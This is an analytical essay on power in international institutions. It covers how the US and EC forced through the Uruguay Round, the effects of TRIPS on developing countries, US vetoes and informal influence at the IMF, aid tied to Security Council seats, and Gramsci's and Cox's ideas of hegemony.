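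GATT's rules made withdrawal attractive. An amendment needed the support of two-thirds of the members and bound only the members that accepted it, and a change to the most-favoured-nation rule needed the support of all of them. As long as GATT stayed in force, a country could reject the new agreements and keep its tariff rights.

Steinberg, who once worked as a lawyer for the US Trade Representative, writes that American and European negotiators agreed in 1991 on a plan they called "the power play". They would withdraw from the 1947 treaty and sign a new one, GATT 1994, which was the same in substance but legally distinct. Their old promise of most-favoured-nation treatment would lapse, and they would make the new promise only to countries that accepted all of the WTO's multilateral agreements, including those that developing countries had previously rejected. Any government that refused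 would lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

The final bargaining was also mostly between the United States and the European Community. On 7 December 1993, their chief negotiators brought bilateral deals on a wide range of issues to Geneva and asked the head of GATT to turn them into a general agreement within eight days (Raghavan, *US, EC Press Others to Fall in Line*, 1993). On 15 December, the full negotiating committee adopted the principal texts by consensus, about 550 pages in all (Kenneth Simmonds's lecture *Closing the Uruguay Round*, 1994). After the WTO opened, the United States and the Community left the old GATT treaty, which expired at the end of 1995.

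In terms of the worked example, the old GATT was worth 10 to a weaker state, WTO membership 6, and staying outside the WTO 4. The actual proportions are an empirical matter, but the ranking is Gruber's. Every state could veto the new texts, but the veto was useless because a state that used it could no longer keep the old GATT terms.

Steinberg's earlier article *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) finds the same pattern across the history of GATT. Governments launch a round by bargaining within the rules, where equal votes carry some weight and the results are fairly even, but they use market power to close it, which is when the binding law is made. Steinberg calls consensus in the WTO "organized hypocrisy", but he thinks it helps powerful states because hearing every delegation lets the United States and Europe learn what the others want and will tolerate, and then draft a package that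 nobody blocks.

Focus on the Global South's *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003), which drew on accounts from developing-country delegates, describes most of them as silently accepting decisions against their better judgement for fear of displeasing powerful members. Its authors were campaigning against the WTO, and delegates have an incentive to blame pressure for deals that prove unpopular at home. Still, silence counts as agreement under a consensus rule, so the official record would look the same whether or not these accounts were true.

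The Americans and Europeans didn't have to shut any country out immediately for their threat to work. Once access was no longer a right, either of them could raise a tariff whenever it wanted something. They might not have gone as far as shutting countries out, since their own importers would have paid more for those countries' goods. They also had to act together. Steinberg calculates that the American share of GATT members' combined output fell from about 65 per cent in the early years to less than 40 per cent by 1973. The United States could largely write the rules by itself in the 1940s but needed Europe by the 1990s. The Uruguay Round therefore looks more like the work of a declining hegemon that found a partner in time than of one at its peak.

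This case differs morally from Gruber's others because GATT members owed one another most-favoured-nation treatment and two of them arranged to stop owing it, whereas Canada and the United States had never promised Mexico to keep trading as before. The treaty allowed members to withdraw, so this was lawful, but it is closer to a threat than to an offer. *Making Offers They Can't Refuse*, a philosophical article on the WTO, argues that the distinction between threats and offers is less important than it looks. On its account, a state is dominated when it depends on a relationship with a more powerful state and has little control over how that state uses its power. If a country urgently needs access to a market, the state that controls the market can dominate it just by deciding what to offer and when to withhold it. The power is objectionable on this view even if the deal turns out well, so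 the argument doesn't establish whether the weaker states ended up worse off.

### Who gained from the patent rules?

The WTO agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) is the strongest candidate for an agreement that left weaker states worse off. It requires members to grant patents in every field of technology for at least twenty years from the date of application. The United States had to make only modest changes to its law, while India had to make large ones because since 1970 it had patented only methods of making medicines, not the medicines themselves. An Indian company could copy a new drug if it found another way to make it, and Indian medicines were among the cheapest in the world.

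The same rules applied to everyone, but companies in a few rich countries owned most of the world's patents, so the obligation mainly required other countries to pay them. This is a simple case of asymmetric binding. Robert Wade adds in *The Ringmaster of Doha* that the two sides' duties were not equally enforceable. A developing country that failed to protect patents could lose access to export markets through the WTO's dispute procedure. The rich countries agreed in principle to transfer technology, but were unlikely to be penalized if they didn't. Medina de Souza (2015), in *The Power of Law or the Law of Power?*, complains that liberal scholars admired the new dispute procedure and overlooked the unequal rules it would enforce.

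The economist Phillip McCalman estimated in 2001 how much income the stronger patents would move between countries, and found that the United States would gain by far the most. The World Bank updated his figures in *Global Economic Prospects 2002*, putting the net gain at about $19 billion a year for the United States and nearly $7 billion for Germany. It estimated losses of about $15 billion for South Korea, $5 billion for China, $2.5 billion for Mexico and just under $1 billion for India.

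These numbers are rough. McCalman's original estimates had Britain and Japan losing, while the World Bank's had them gaining, which shows how much the results depend on the data. The method values existing inventions under stronger protection but leaves out new ones that the protection might encourage. It also counts only the payments, although buyers can lose far more than patent owners gain. In 2006, Shubham Chaudhuri, Pinelopi Goldberg and Panle Jia estimated that if patents had removed the Indian versions of one family of antibiotics from India's market, the country would have lost about $305 million a year, mostly because patients would have paid more or gone without. Foreign drug companies would have earned only about $20 million extra.

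The effect in India was milder than those forecasts. Mark Duggan, Craig Garthwaite and Aparajita Goyal found in 2016 that a patent raised the price of a drug there by only 3 to 6 per cent on average, with little effect on the quantity sold. India had used its whole transition period, which ran to 2005, and then passed a law that refuses patents on minor changes to known drugs. The new patents also did not cover older medicines. The agreement almost certainly made most developing countries worse off on patents. A government with good lawyers and a large drug industry could keep the loss well below what the treaty's critics expected, but few poor countries have either.

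### What the weaker states got in return

The package that included patent rules also gave developing countries something they had wanted for decades, an end to rich countries' quotas on textile and clothing imports. These quotas dated from 1961 and, as Patterson and Patterson note, directly contradicted GATT rules. The WTO agreements phased them out over ten years. President Clinton's *Memorandum on Trade Agreements Resulting from the Uruguay Round* (1993) described this to Congress as a gradual return to normal rules in exchange for benefits from developing countries. Importing countries were allowed to keep about half of the trade under quota until the last day, and they mostly did, but the quotas ended on schedule on 1 January 2005. Bangladesh, which many observers expected to lose its clothing industry to China, raised its clothing exports from about $6 billion that year to more than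 $40 billion in the early 2020s.

Developing countries fared less well in agriculture. Nicolas Lamp (2013), in *Lawmaking in the Multilateral Trading System*, notes that the new rules gave allowances for trade-distorting farm subsidies to countries that had paid them in the past, most of which were rich. Other countries could not introduce such subsidies above a low threshold. Lamp describes a 2003 meeting in Cancún at which a group of developing countries asked the US Trade Representative, Robert Zoellick, for cuts in these subsidies. Zoellick wrote down their demands and asked what they would give in return. Nobody answered, though they might have said that they had already made their concessions.

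The best-known estimate for the package as a whole, by Glenn Harrison, Thomas Rutherford and David Tarr in 1997, put the world's gain from freer trade at about $93 billion a year in the short run. Developing countries gained as a group, although some lost at first. The estimate leaves out patents, and combining it with the World Bank's figures suggests that a country could easily gain from trade and still lose overall. South Korea may have been one such country. A net loss for developing countries taken together is unproven, but Gruber's theory requires only that some members lost and signed anyway.

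A harder reply is that the old GATT was worth 10 only if the strong states left it alone, and they had already stopped doing so. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the American government retaliate against foreign practices it judges unfair. In 1988 President Ronald Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not patent medicines. South Korea had strengthened its patent law a little earlier, after a Section 301 case. If such pressure had cut a country's position from 10 to 5 before the round ended, then joining the WTO at 6 was a gain, because the WTO offered at least some protection from being singled out. But SUNS (1994), a Geneva trade bulletin, reported that the American administration intended to keep using Section 301 in areas the new agreements did not cover.

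This reply explains well why weaker states signed, but it is a poor defence of the terms. The United States both applied the pressure and offered relief from it. Whether a weak state gained depends on whether its position under the agreement is compared with its position before the pressure began or after. A strong state that can worsen the starting point can make almost any agreement look like an improvement.

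More recent evidence is ambiguous in the same way. *Rewriting Trade History* (2025), from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, defends the WTO's guarantee of equal treatment against the "Turnberry system" of bilateral tariff deals that Washington has been making. A supporter of the liberal order can fairly say that weaker states value the rules and miss them when the rules weaken. Gruber would also expect this, because the members of his pact prefer 6 to 4.

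### The Doha declaration

Weaker states have since won changes to TRIPS, most importantly on medicines. By 2000 the drugs that keep people with HIV alive cost more than $10,000 per patient a year in rich countries. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of such drugs for $350 a year, which it could do because India's transition period under TRIPS had not ended. African governments, Brazil and India wanted assurance that buying or making such copies would not bring a WTO complaint.

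In November 2001, at the WTO ministerial conference in Doha, developing countries secured a declaration on public health and TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement. It states that the agreement should not prevent members from protecting public health. It also confirms that each government may choose its grounds for issuing compulsory licences, which allow a company to make a patented product without the owner's consent. Ministers gave the poorest countries until 2016 to start granting patents on medicines, and the WTO later extended the deadline to 2033.

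The United States had opposed much of this, so the declaration is evidence that weaker members can change the rules. It helped them that the price of AIDS drugs had become a public scandal, and that the American government had itself threatened to override a patent on an antibiotic after the anthrax attacks of that autumn. The rich countries also wanted agreement at Doha to launch a new trade round, and according to Steinberg, equal votes count most when a round is being launched.

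Gruber (2003) argues in *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations* that those who benefit from an institution have a reason to make concessions like this, because flexible terms make the losers less likely to challenge it if they ever get the chance. That may be true, but an argument that counts both rigid and generous terms as signs of power is hard to test. A reasonable check is how far a concession returns weaker states to their earlier position. Doha did not restore India's old freedom to refuse patents on medicines. In 2003, ministers set up a procedure for countries without drug factories to import copies, but in its first twenty years only Rwanda imported medicine under it. Meanwhile, the United States wrote stricter patent terms into many of its bilateral trade agreements, where it faced one small partner at a time.

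Steinberg argued in 2009 that the United States and the European Union could not repeat the power play. Developing countries had learned to combine their demands so that no single concession could split them, and together they blocked proposals they disliked. The bilateral agreements had also weakened the threat, because they gave many countries a separate guarantee of market access that would remain if the WTO's ended. That guarantee proved weaker than he expected, since the American tariff increases of 2025 also applied to South Korea and Australia despite their free trade agreements with the United States.

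The veto has proved more durable, but it protects whatever is already in the rules. Before 1994, consensus would have let a developing country keep the old GATT, but the power play bypassed it. Since then, anyone who wants to loosen the patent rules has needed everyone's agreement, including the countries where the patent owners live. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents and related rights on Covid-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. More than a hundred governments came to support some form of the idea. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted. In June 2022, long after most people in rich countries had been vaccinated, ministers agreed to a much narrower measure that covered only patents on vaccines.

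## How does one member keep control of a body that belongs to many?

Any member of the WTO can block a change to its rules. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, the United States is the only one of 191 members that can do this alone. This veto follows from the way the Fund counts votes, although the Fund's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, does not mention an American veto.

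### The arithmetic of the veto

Each IMF member has a quota, a sum in the Fund's unit of account, the special drawing right (SDR). According to the IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (2026), the quota determines most of a member's voting power and how much it must pay in, guides how much it may borrow, and sets its share of any new SDRs the Fund creates. Governments can exchange SDRs for dollars or other currencies.

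Each IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Ethiopia, a borrower from the Fund, has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs, which gives it 3,007 votes. Basic votes make up nearly a third of its total of 4,459. That total is only 0.09 per cent of all votes, according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota Increase*. The United States has 16.49 per cent.

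Most everyday IMF decisions, including the approval of a loan, need half of the votes cast. Major decisions, such as changing quotas, creating SDRs or amending the Articles, need 85 per cent of all votes. The United States holds 16.49 per cent, so if every other member supports such a change, they have only 83.51 per cent and it fails. Any group with more than 15 per cent can also block a change. Japan, China and Germany could do so together, but they would have to agree.

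In the 1940s an amendment to the Fund's rules needed 80 per cent of the votes, and the United States had almost a third. As the American share fell towards 20 per cent in the 1970s, members raised the requirement to 85 per cent, with effect from 1978. This is a very clear case of lock-in, because the higher threshold let the United States keep its veto with a smaller share of the votes. The six countries of the European Economic Community also wanted high thresholds. In 1969 they had obtained an 85 per cent rule for general changes in quotas, which let them block such changes if they voted together.

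The American veto influenced both the timing and the size of the world's largest SDR allocation. In spring 2020, early in the pandemic, many governments wanted the Fund to create a large amount of new SDRs for members short of reserves. The Trump administration refused. The Biden administration agreed the following year, and in August 2021 the Fund created SDRs worth $650 billion. American law lets the Treasury support an allocation without a vote in Congress if the United States' share is no larger than its quota in the Fund. The American share of the $650 billion was about $113 billion, just under that limit.

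### A reform that waits for Congress

A veto can also delay changes that the veto holder supports. In December 2010, with American support, the Fund's governors agreed to double the quotas and give emerging economies a larger share. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) explains that the main parts needed acceptance by 113 members with 85 per cent of the votes. They therefore could not take effect without the United States, and Congress did not approve them until December 2015. The reforms took effect the next month and, according to the IMF, put Brazil, China, India and Russia among its ten largest members. During the delay, China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Britain, Germany and France joined despite American objections.

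A quota increase is again waiting for the consent of the United States. In December 2023 the governors proposed raising every quota by 50 per cent, with a matching reduction in the money the Fund can borrow from members under standing credit lines. No member's share would change, so the United States would keep its veto. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) reports that by 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent of quotas had consented, including China, India and Brazil, but not the United States. The US quota share is about 17.4 per cent, a little above its share of the votes. Even if the other 58 missing members had all consented, the total would have reached only about 82.6 per cent, short of the 85 per cent needed. The Fund has since moved the deadline twice, most recently to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's 2026 paper of the same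 title.

Nobody in Washington seems to be delaying this increase to protect the veto, which it would not affect. Lawder and Shalal of Reuters reported in April 2026 that Treasury secretaries of both parties had supported the increase. Some Republicans in Congress think it favours China, because the deal also promises to revise the shares later. The Bretton Woods Committee's *The President's FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions* attributes most of the delay to a disagreement among American budget offices about how to count the cost. In mid-October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to get approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

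The separation of powers has made American promises less credible at the IMF, though Ikenberry counts it among the sources of their credibility. A president can promise a reform that Congress then fails to approve, and 190 other governments have to wait. This kind of asymmetric binding can arise without any plan to entrench American power.

The argument over shares is harder to settle. China has 6.40 per cent of IMF quotas and Japan has 6.47, although China's economy is more than four times as large. The IMF's formula, agreed in 2008, would give China roughly twice its present share. But the IMF cannot change a member's quota without that member's consent, so shares shift only when some members accept smaller increases than others. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says redistribution has stalled because more powerful countries do not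 want to make room, citing Japan as an example. Several European countries also have more votes than their economies justify. The present shares therefore protect a group of older powers as well as the dominant power.

The United States would lose its veto if its share of the votes fell by just one and a half percentage points. The Diriyah principles make a sudden fall unlikely. Under them, shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but no single review should bring "excessive change". The Articles also require a review only every five years. Much will depend on the new formula members have agreed to work on. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates, so a formula based on that alone would increase its share, while one that gave more weight to trade would favour Europe.

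### Influence without votes

The veto cannot explain American influence over loans, because a loan needs only half of the votes. In November 1981 the Fund approved its largest loan up to then, to India, even though the Reagan administration disliked the loan and abstained. If Washington does get its way over lending, it must usually do so by some other means.

Randall Stone, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that international organisations run on two sets of rules. The formal rules cover votes and written procedures, and they give smaller members more say than they would have in a direct contest with the leading state. The informal rules, which he calls informal governance, are unwritten practices that let the leading state take over a decision when its important interests are at stake. Other members tolerate this as long as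 it remains the exception.

For an ordinary loan, Fund staff negotiate a programme with the borrowing government that includes conditions, such as a smaller budget deficit or the sale of a state bank. Management takes the agreement to the Executive Board, whose 25 directors represent the members. The Board nearly always approves it, usually without a formal vote. The Fund then pays out the money in instalments as the government meets the conditions.

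By then it is late to change much, so a government that wants a different programme has to speak to management or staff earlier. The American Treasury is well placed to do this because its offices are a short walk from the Fund's headquarters and, by custom, an American holds the Fund's second-highest post. Other governments may never learn of these conversations.

Two crises of the 1990s fit Stone's account. When Mexico ran out of dollars in early 1995, Congress balked at a rescue, so the Clinton administration had to assemble one without it. The Fund's management raised its planned contribution from $7.8 billion to $17.8 billion at very short notice. Several European directors abstained in protest, but the loan passed. In late 1997 a senior Treasury official, David Lipton, flew to Seoul while the Fund's team was negotiating with the South Korean government. The resulting programme required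 South Korea to open its financial markets to foreigners faster, which American officials had wanted for years.

### Why weaker members put up with it

To see how much interference a small member might accept, suppose the organisation will take 100 decisions that affect that member. Each decision made under the ordinary rules is worth 1 to the member, and each one the leading state takes over is worth −3. Being outside the organisation is worth 50.

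If the leading state takes over 5 decisions, the small member gets 95 − 15 = 80 and stays. If it takes over 15, the small member gets 85 − 45 = 40 and is better off leaving. The small member will accept at most 12. A leading state that wants to keep its members therefore has to save its interventions for the decisions it cares about most, which is, up to a point, real restraint.

But the limit depends on how attractive leaving is. If life outside is worth only 20, the small member will accept up to 20 interventions. Stone's argument connects to Gruber's here, because a state with go-it-alone power can make life outside worse for others and then interfere more often without losing any members.

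Weak members have other reasons to accept the arrangement. The Fund can lend because rich countries put money into it, and they would put in less if borrowers could outvote them. An intervention can also help a weak member, as it helped Mexico, so a government that expects to be useful to Washington one day may not want to abolish the practice.

Stone's statistical work on loan conditions supports his argument. Governments that mattered to the United States got lighter terms mainly when they were in serious financial trouble, and American influence was hard to find in ordinary cases. But it is hard to decide which governments mattered, because a researcher who learns that a country got an easy loan can almost always find a reason why Washington cared about it.

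Earlier studies measured friendship with the United States by votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Strom Thacker found in 1999 that governments whose votes moved towards the American position were more likely to get a loan from the Fund. But a new finance minister who favours open markets might cause both the loan and the friendlier votes. A better test would use a country that becomes important to Washington for a reason unrelated to its economy and stops being important on a known date. Temporary membership of the UN Security Council comes close to meeting these conditions.

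### A veto that cannot shrink

The Security Council can order sanctions and authorise war, and its decisions bind all UN members. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. A decision on anything except procedure needs nine votes in favour and fails if a permanent member votes against it. A permanent member can therefore block any sanctions against itself.

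The UN Charter also protects the veto from repeal. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of the member states (129 of today's 193), including all five permanent members. France alone could therefore block an amendment to abolish the veto, even if the other 192 members ratified it. Unlike the American position at the IMF, which depends on a share that can fall, a permanent member's position on the Council doesn't depend on its strength, so Britain and France kept theirs as they lost their empires.

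Smaller states understood the veto when they accepted it. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Australia led an effort to weaken it. Tom Connally, an American senator in the negotiations, told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy. The great powers would not join the United Nations without the veto, and most governments reasonably preferred to accept it.

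The amendment rule has allowed some change. In 1963, after dozens of former colonies had joined, the General Assembly voted to raise the number of elected seats on the Council from six to ten, leaving the veto as it was. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained. All four ratified the change within two years, probably because none wanted to be the government that shut out Africa and Asia.

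The UN Security Council is a poor tool for a single hegemon because America's rivals have the same veto. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's approval because Russia and China would have blocked it. A veto also can only block resolutions. To pass one, the United States needs eight other votes, some of which must come from elected members.

### What a temporary seat is worth

The General Assembly elects five countries to the Council each year for two-year terms that begin in January. A country cannot serve two terms in a row, so its vote is valuable only for those two years. If the United States pays for votes, its aid to a country should rise when the term begins and fall when it ends.

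Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker tested this in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006). They used aid figures from 1946 to 2001 to compare each developing country on the Council with the same country off it, while allowing for changes that affected all countries in a given year. American aid rose by 59 per cent during a term, or about $16 million a year for a typical country. The increase began around the time of the country's election to the Council and disappeared almost as soon as its term ended.

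To test whether the increase was larger when votes mattered more, they sorted the years by how often the *New York Times* wrote about the Council. In the busiest years, an elected member could expect about $45 million extra from the United States. Aid from UN agencies also rose, by 8 per cent on average, and most of the increase came from UNICEF, the children's agency, which has always had an American head.

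The extra aid stops when a country's Council term ends, which is good evidence that membership causes it. A country might win a seat because it is doing well or is already in favour with Washington, but neither would explain why the aid then stops. Axel Dreher and three colleagues studied 180 Council elections between 1970 and 2005 and found that larger countries won more often, that regions rotated seats among their members, and that receiving aid did not predict winning.

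Bilateral aid is American money, but the IMF's money belongs to all its members. In *Global Horse Trading* (2009), Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland studied IMF programmes using data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004. Elected members of the UN Security Council were more likely than other countries to be in a programme, even after the study controlled for economic conditions, politics and lasting differences between countries. In *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), they examined up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, and found that Council members' loans had about 30 per cent fewer conditions than other countries' loans.

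The evidence on the IMF is weaker than the evidence on aid. Only a minority of the 314 arrangements involved a Council member, so a few unusual cases could strongly affect the result. A count of conditions is also a rough measure of severity, since one order to cut pensions can hurt more than five requests for better statistics. And governments have to ask for loans. Some may apply while they are on the Council because they expect easy terms, which would still reflect favouritism. Others may apply because a seat brings their officials into closer contact with rich countries, which might not reflect favouritism.

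It is also unclear which state is granting the favour. The United States, Britain and France are permanent members of the Council and large shareholders in the Fund, and Germany and Japan care about Council decisions too. The 2015 article attributes the softer terms to the Fund's major shareholders generally. In 2013, Daniel Lim and Vreeland found a similar pattern at the Asian Development Bank, where Japan has the most influence. Elected Council members in Asia got more of the bank's loans, which suggests that any rich state with a strong position in a lending body can do the same.

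These studies are usually read as proof that the hegemon bends common institutions to its own ends. They also support Ikenberry in one respect, because a state that could ignore the Council would have no reason to pay for votes there. Washington valued the approval of nine members, which was cheap at $16 million a year for a typical elected member.

### What the staff and other shareholders want

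The United States doesn't control most of what the Fund does. The IMF says its Board works largely from papers prepared by management and staff, who therefore decide much of what the directors consider. Some of the Fund's most contested policies began with management and staff. In the mid-1990s its French managing director, Michel Camdessus, tried to amend the Articles so that the Fund could press members to let capital cross their borders freely. Rawi Abdelal's *Capital Rules* (2007) finds that European officials did more to write such rules and that the US Treasury was lukewarm about the amendment, though critics often call it an American project. The attempt failed after the Asian crisis. Staff economists may still want much of what Washington wants without being told, since many of them, like many finance ministers, trained at American universities.

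Other large shareholders also get their way. Mark Copelovitch studied 197 loans to 47 countries between 1984 and 2003 and argued that the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France control lending together. The Fund lent more where these countries' banks had more money at risk, and its staff had more freedom where the five disagreed. In May 2010 European governments wanted the Fund to help Greece. The rules for such a large loan required the staff to say with confidence that Greece could repay its debts, and they could not. The Board changed the rule and approved a loan of more than thirty times Greece's quota. This was much like the informal governance Stone describes, though Europe had the most urgent interest in the loan and the United States supported it.

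The Trump administration has recently had mixed results with the Fund. Bessent has pressed it to drop its work on climate change, and said in April 2026 that the Fund and the World Bank were moving in the American direction, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*. That same week he complained about the Fund's gloomy economic forecast, which its staff had published anyway. In October officials from the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder, wanted a joint statement of the members to replace "artificial intelligence" with President Trump's preferred "super intelligence". The members dropped the original phrase but settled on "advanced intelligence technologies" instead, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*.

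### The price of leaving

Stone argues that weaker members are protected mainly by their ability to leave the organisation, or at least to stop needing it. Several Asian governments tried to reduce their need for the IMF after the 1997 financial crisis. During the crisis, Japan had proposed a separate Asian monetary fund with about $100 billion to lend, but it dropped the idea when the US Treasury opposed it and China did not support it. In 2000 Japan, China, South Korea and the countries of Southeast Asia agreed on a network of emergency credit lines instead. The lenders feared they would not be repaid, so at first a member could draw only 10 per cent of its allowance unless it also had an IMF programme. That limit is now 40 per cent, but no member has used the network in a crisis.

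Most of these governments relied on their own savings. South Korea had about $20 billion in foreign reserves at the end of 1997 and has more than $400 billion today. The money earns little and could have gone into other things, but it makes a Korean government much less likely to have to negotiate with the Fund again. When dollars ran short in the autumn of 2008, South Korea already had over $200 billion and still had trouble calming the markets. It arranged to borrow up to $30 billion from the US Federal Reserve rather than go to the IMF. The Federal Reserve could lend without asking the Fund's other members.

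## What did Gramsci mean by hegemony, and how was the idea applied to world order?

Weaker states often accept unequal rules because refusing would leave them worse off. Antonio Gramsci wanted to explain a deeper acceptance, in which people who do badly out of an arrangement still regard it as normal or even fair. He was thinking of classes within a country, mainly Italian workers and peasants, and he wrote little about relations between states.

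Gramsci grew up in Sardinia and became a socialist journalist in Turin. He was leading the Communist Party of Italy when Mussolini's police arrested him in November 1926. Between 1929 and 1935 he wrote about three thousand pages of notes in captivity, which editors later published as the *Prison Notebooks*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* describes them as fragmentary, with no guide to their reading order. He had to write about some subjects indirectly because the prison authorities read the notes, and scholars have argued ever since about what he meant.

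### Why the factories went back to work

In September 1920 more than 400,000 Italian workers occupied their factories. Prime Minister Giovanni Giolitti kept the army out and waited, then brokered a settlement that raised pay and promised the unions a say in management. The workers handed the factories back, but parliament never passed the law on union control.

Gramsci asked why the revolution that succeeded in Russia had failed further west. He thought Western governments could survive the economic crisis that many Marxists expected to bring capitalism down by itself, because schools, churches, newspapers, clubs and professional associations taught people habits and expectations that suited the existing order. He called these institutions civil society. Civil society was weak in Russia, so the Bolsheviks could win by capturing the government. A Western revolutionary party would first have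 to win people over in the schools and clubs, a slow struggle that he called a "war of position".

Russian Marxists had used the word "hegemony" for the workers' leadership of their allies, especially the peasants. Gramsci also applied it to the way a ruling class leads the classes below it. The police and army remain in reserve, and Gramsci wrote of "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion". When workers occupied Italian factories in 1920, Prime Minister Giolitti had troops available but chose to settle the dispute with a pay rise.

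Gramsci used "common sense" to mean the half-examined beliefs that ordinary people take for granted, many of them from religion and folklore. A sharecropper may believe that there have always been masters and that God wants it so, but also know from his own work that the landlord adds nothing to the harvest. Gramsci called this mixture "contradictory consciousness". He thought it usually led to resignation, but that the practical knowledge in it gave a revolutionary party something to build on.

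A ruling class seldom governs alone. Gramsci's "historic bloc" is an alliance of social groups together with the institutions and ideas that hold it in place. Northern Italy's industrialists were too weak to run the new country by themselves, so they allied with southern landowners. The tariff of 1887 protected northern steel and textiles as well as southern wheat, while workers paid more for bread. Middle-class southerners staffed the new state and acted as go-betweens for everyone else.

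Italy's unification was Gramsci's main example of a passive revolution, which is change led from above that adopts some popular demands but leaves the structure of power in place. Between 1859 and 1870 the kingdom of Piedmont absorbed the rest of the peninsula. Italians got the national state that radicals had long demanded, but the great estates survived, and only about 2 per cent of the population could vote in 1861.

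Many of the radicals changed sides. Francesco Crispi, a republican, helped plan Garibaldi's invasion of Sicily in 1860, but declared for the monarchy in 1864 and became the king's prime minister in 1887. Gramsci called this absorption of opposition leaders and ideas into the ruling bloc *trasformismo*. In a prison letter, which the editors quote in a 2020 online copy of his *Selections from Prison Notebooks*, he described how the monarchy absorbed the Action Party of Mazzini and Garibaldi between 1860 and 1876. He thought the process had continued by subtler means, with the philosophy of Benedetto Croce, the most admired Italian thinker of the day, giving the ruling group the "gastric juices" to digest new opponents.

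### Why a ruling group gives things away

In *Selections from the Prison Notebooks*, Gramsci writes that a group that wants to lead must take account of the interests of those it leads and make economic sacrifices for them. He calls the result a "compromise equilibrium". But the sacrifices "cannot touch the essential", by which he means the leading group's decisive role in the economy. In 1920, for example, the factory owners could use some of their profits to raise wages, but they had to keep the factories.

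Ikenberry treats American concessions after 1945 as evidence that the United States restrained itself. Gramsci would have expected real concessions from any ruling group that hoped to lead by consent, so he could have accepted nearly all of Ikenberry's history. He would have asked what the concessions protected. When Washington retreated from free trade to satisfy the British and the French, it may have been sharing the gains of cooperation, as Ikenberry argues. It may also have been giving up a little to keep Western Europe's economies open to American business and its communist parties out of office. Both can be true of the same concession, so the concession alone cannot show which mattered more.

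### Cox takes the idea abroad

Worth (2010), in *Recasting Gramsci in international politics*, calls Gramsci's influence on critical theories of international relations profound. That influence came largely through Robert Cox, a Canadian who worked for about 25 years at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, before he became an academic. Cox applied Gramsci to world order in two articles, from 1981 and 1983. The second is also available in Spanish as *Gramsci, hegemonía y relaciones internacionales* (Cox, 2016).

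Between the world wars, the United States already had by far the largest economy, yet no stable order formed around it. Cox concluded from this that a stable order needs more than one very powerful state. Industry and weapons have to fit with widely shared ideas about how the world should work, and with institutions that seem to serve everyone. When they do, weaker states accept the leader as legitimate, and it rarely has to use force. Cox called this "hegemony" and used "domination" for the rule of a strong state that lacks such acceptance.

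By this standard, Cox found only two hegemonic periods since 1845. In the first, until about 1875, Britain spread free trade and the gold standard as general truths of economics, though they particularly suited Britain, which had the most factories and ships. Rivals then challenged Britain, and most of them returned to protectionism. The United States founded the next hegemonic order in 1945, and he thought it was in trouble by the late 1960s. He considered all these dates provisional.

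Cox also kept Gramsci's attention to class. In his account, world hegemony begins when a country's dominant class extends abroad the way of producing and governing it has established at home. Elites elsewhere copy parts of the model without going through the social upheaval that produced it, so their countries experience a passive revolution. Brazil's military government of 1964 to 1985 is a fair example. It welcomed foreign carmakers and expanded the steel industry, but kept the unions under control and left most large estates intact.

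An order of this kind has supporters in every member country, and some people in the leading country lose from it. Cox's approach therefore suits cases like NAFTA better than Gruber's does, because President Salinas and Mexico's maize farmers had different stakes in the agreement.

### How international organisations support an order

Cox named five features that give international organisations a role in hegemony. They contain rules that help the hegemonic world order expand, they are products of that order, they make its norms seem legitimate, they draw in elites from weaker countries, and they absorb ideas that oppose it.

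The rules on money and trade matter most for expansion, and in Cox's view they work because they are flexible. Under the gold standard, a country that was losing gold had to raise interest rates and let wages and employment fall. The Bretton Woods rules let governments devalue their currencies and restrict movements of capital, which gave them more room to protect jobs. In return, they had to keep moving towards an open world economy. A government that could limit the economic harm at home had less reason to stay out of the system.

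The organisations are products of the order in the sense that the leading state proposes them or at least supports them. It then secures agreement by consulting the second-tier powers before the rest. The United States and the European Community concluded the Uruguay Round this way. Cox also observed, almost thirty years before Randall Stone's book on the IMF, that informal influence operates beneath the formal voting rules. A realist such as Mearsheimer could accept all of this, since it requires only that strong states shape institutions.

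Cox also claimed that international institutions lend legitimacy to one side of arguments inside member states. When the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members were mostly rich countries, recommended controlling inflation through the money supply, it strengthened politicians who already wanted to do so against those who worried more about unemployment. The ILO promoted talks between governments, employers and unions as the proper way to settle labour questions. That practice came from the rich industrial countries, but in much of the world most workers had no union.

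Cox had watched able people from poorer countries join international organisations hoping to change them from within. He thought they would at best bring home some modern techniques, and only those that suited the people already in power there. He compared hegemony to a pillow that absorbs an attacker's blows until the attacker finds it comfortable and settles down on it.

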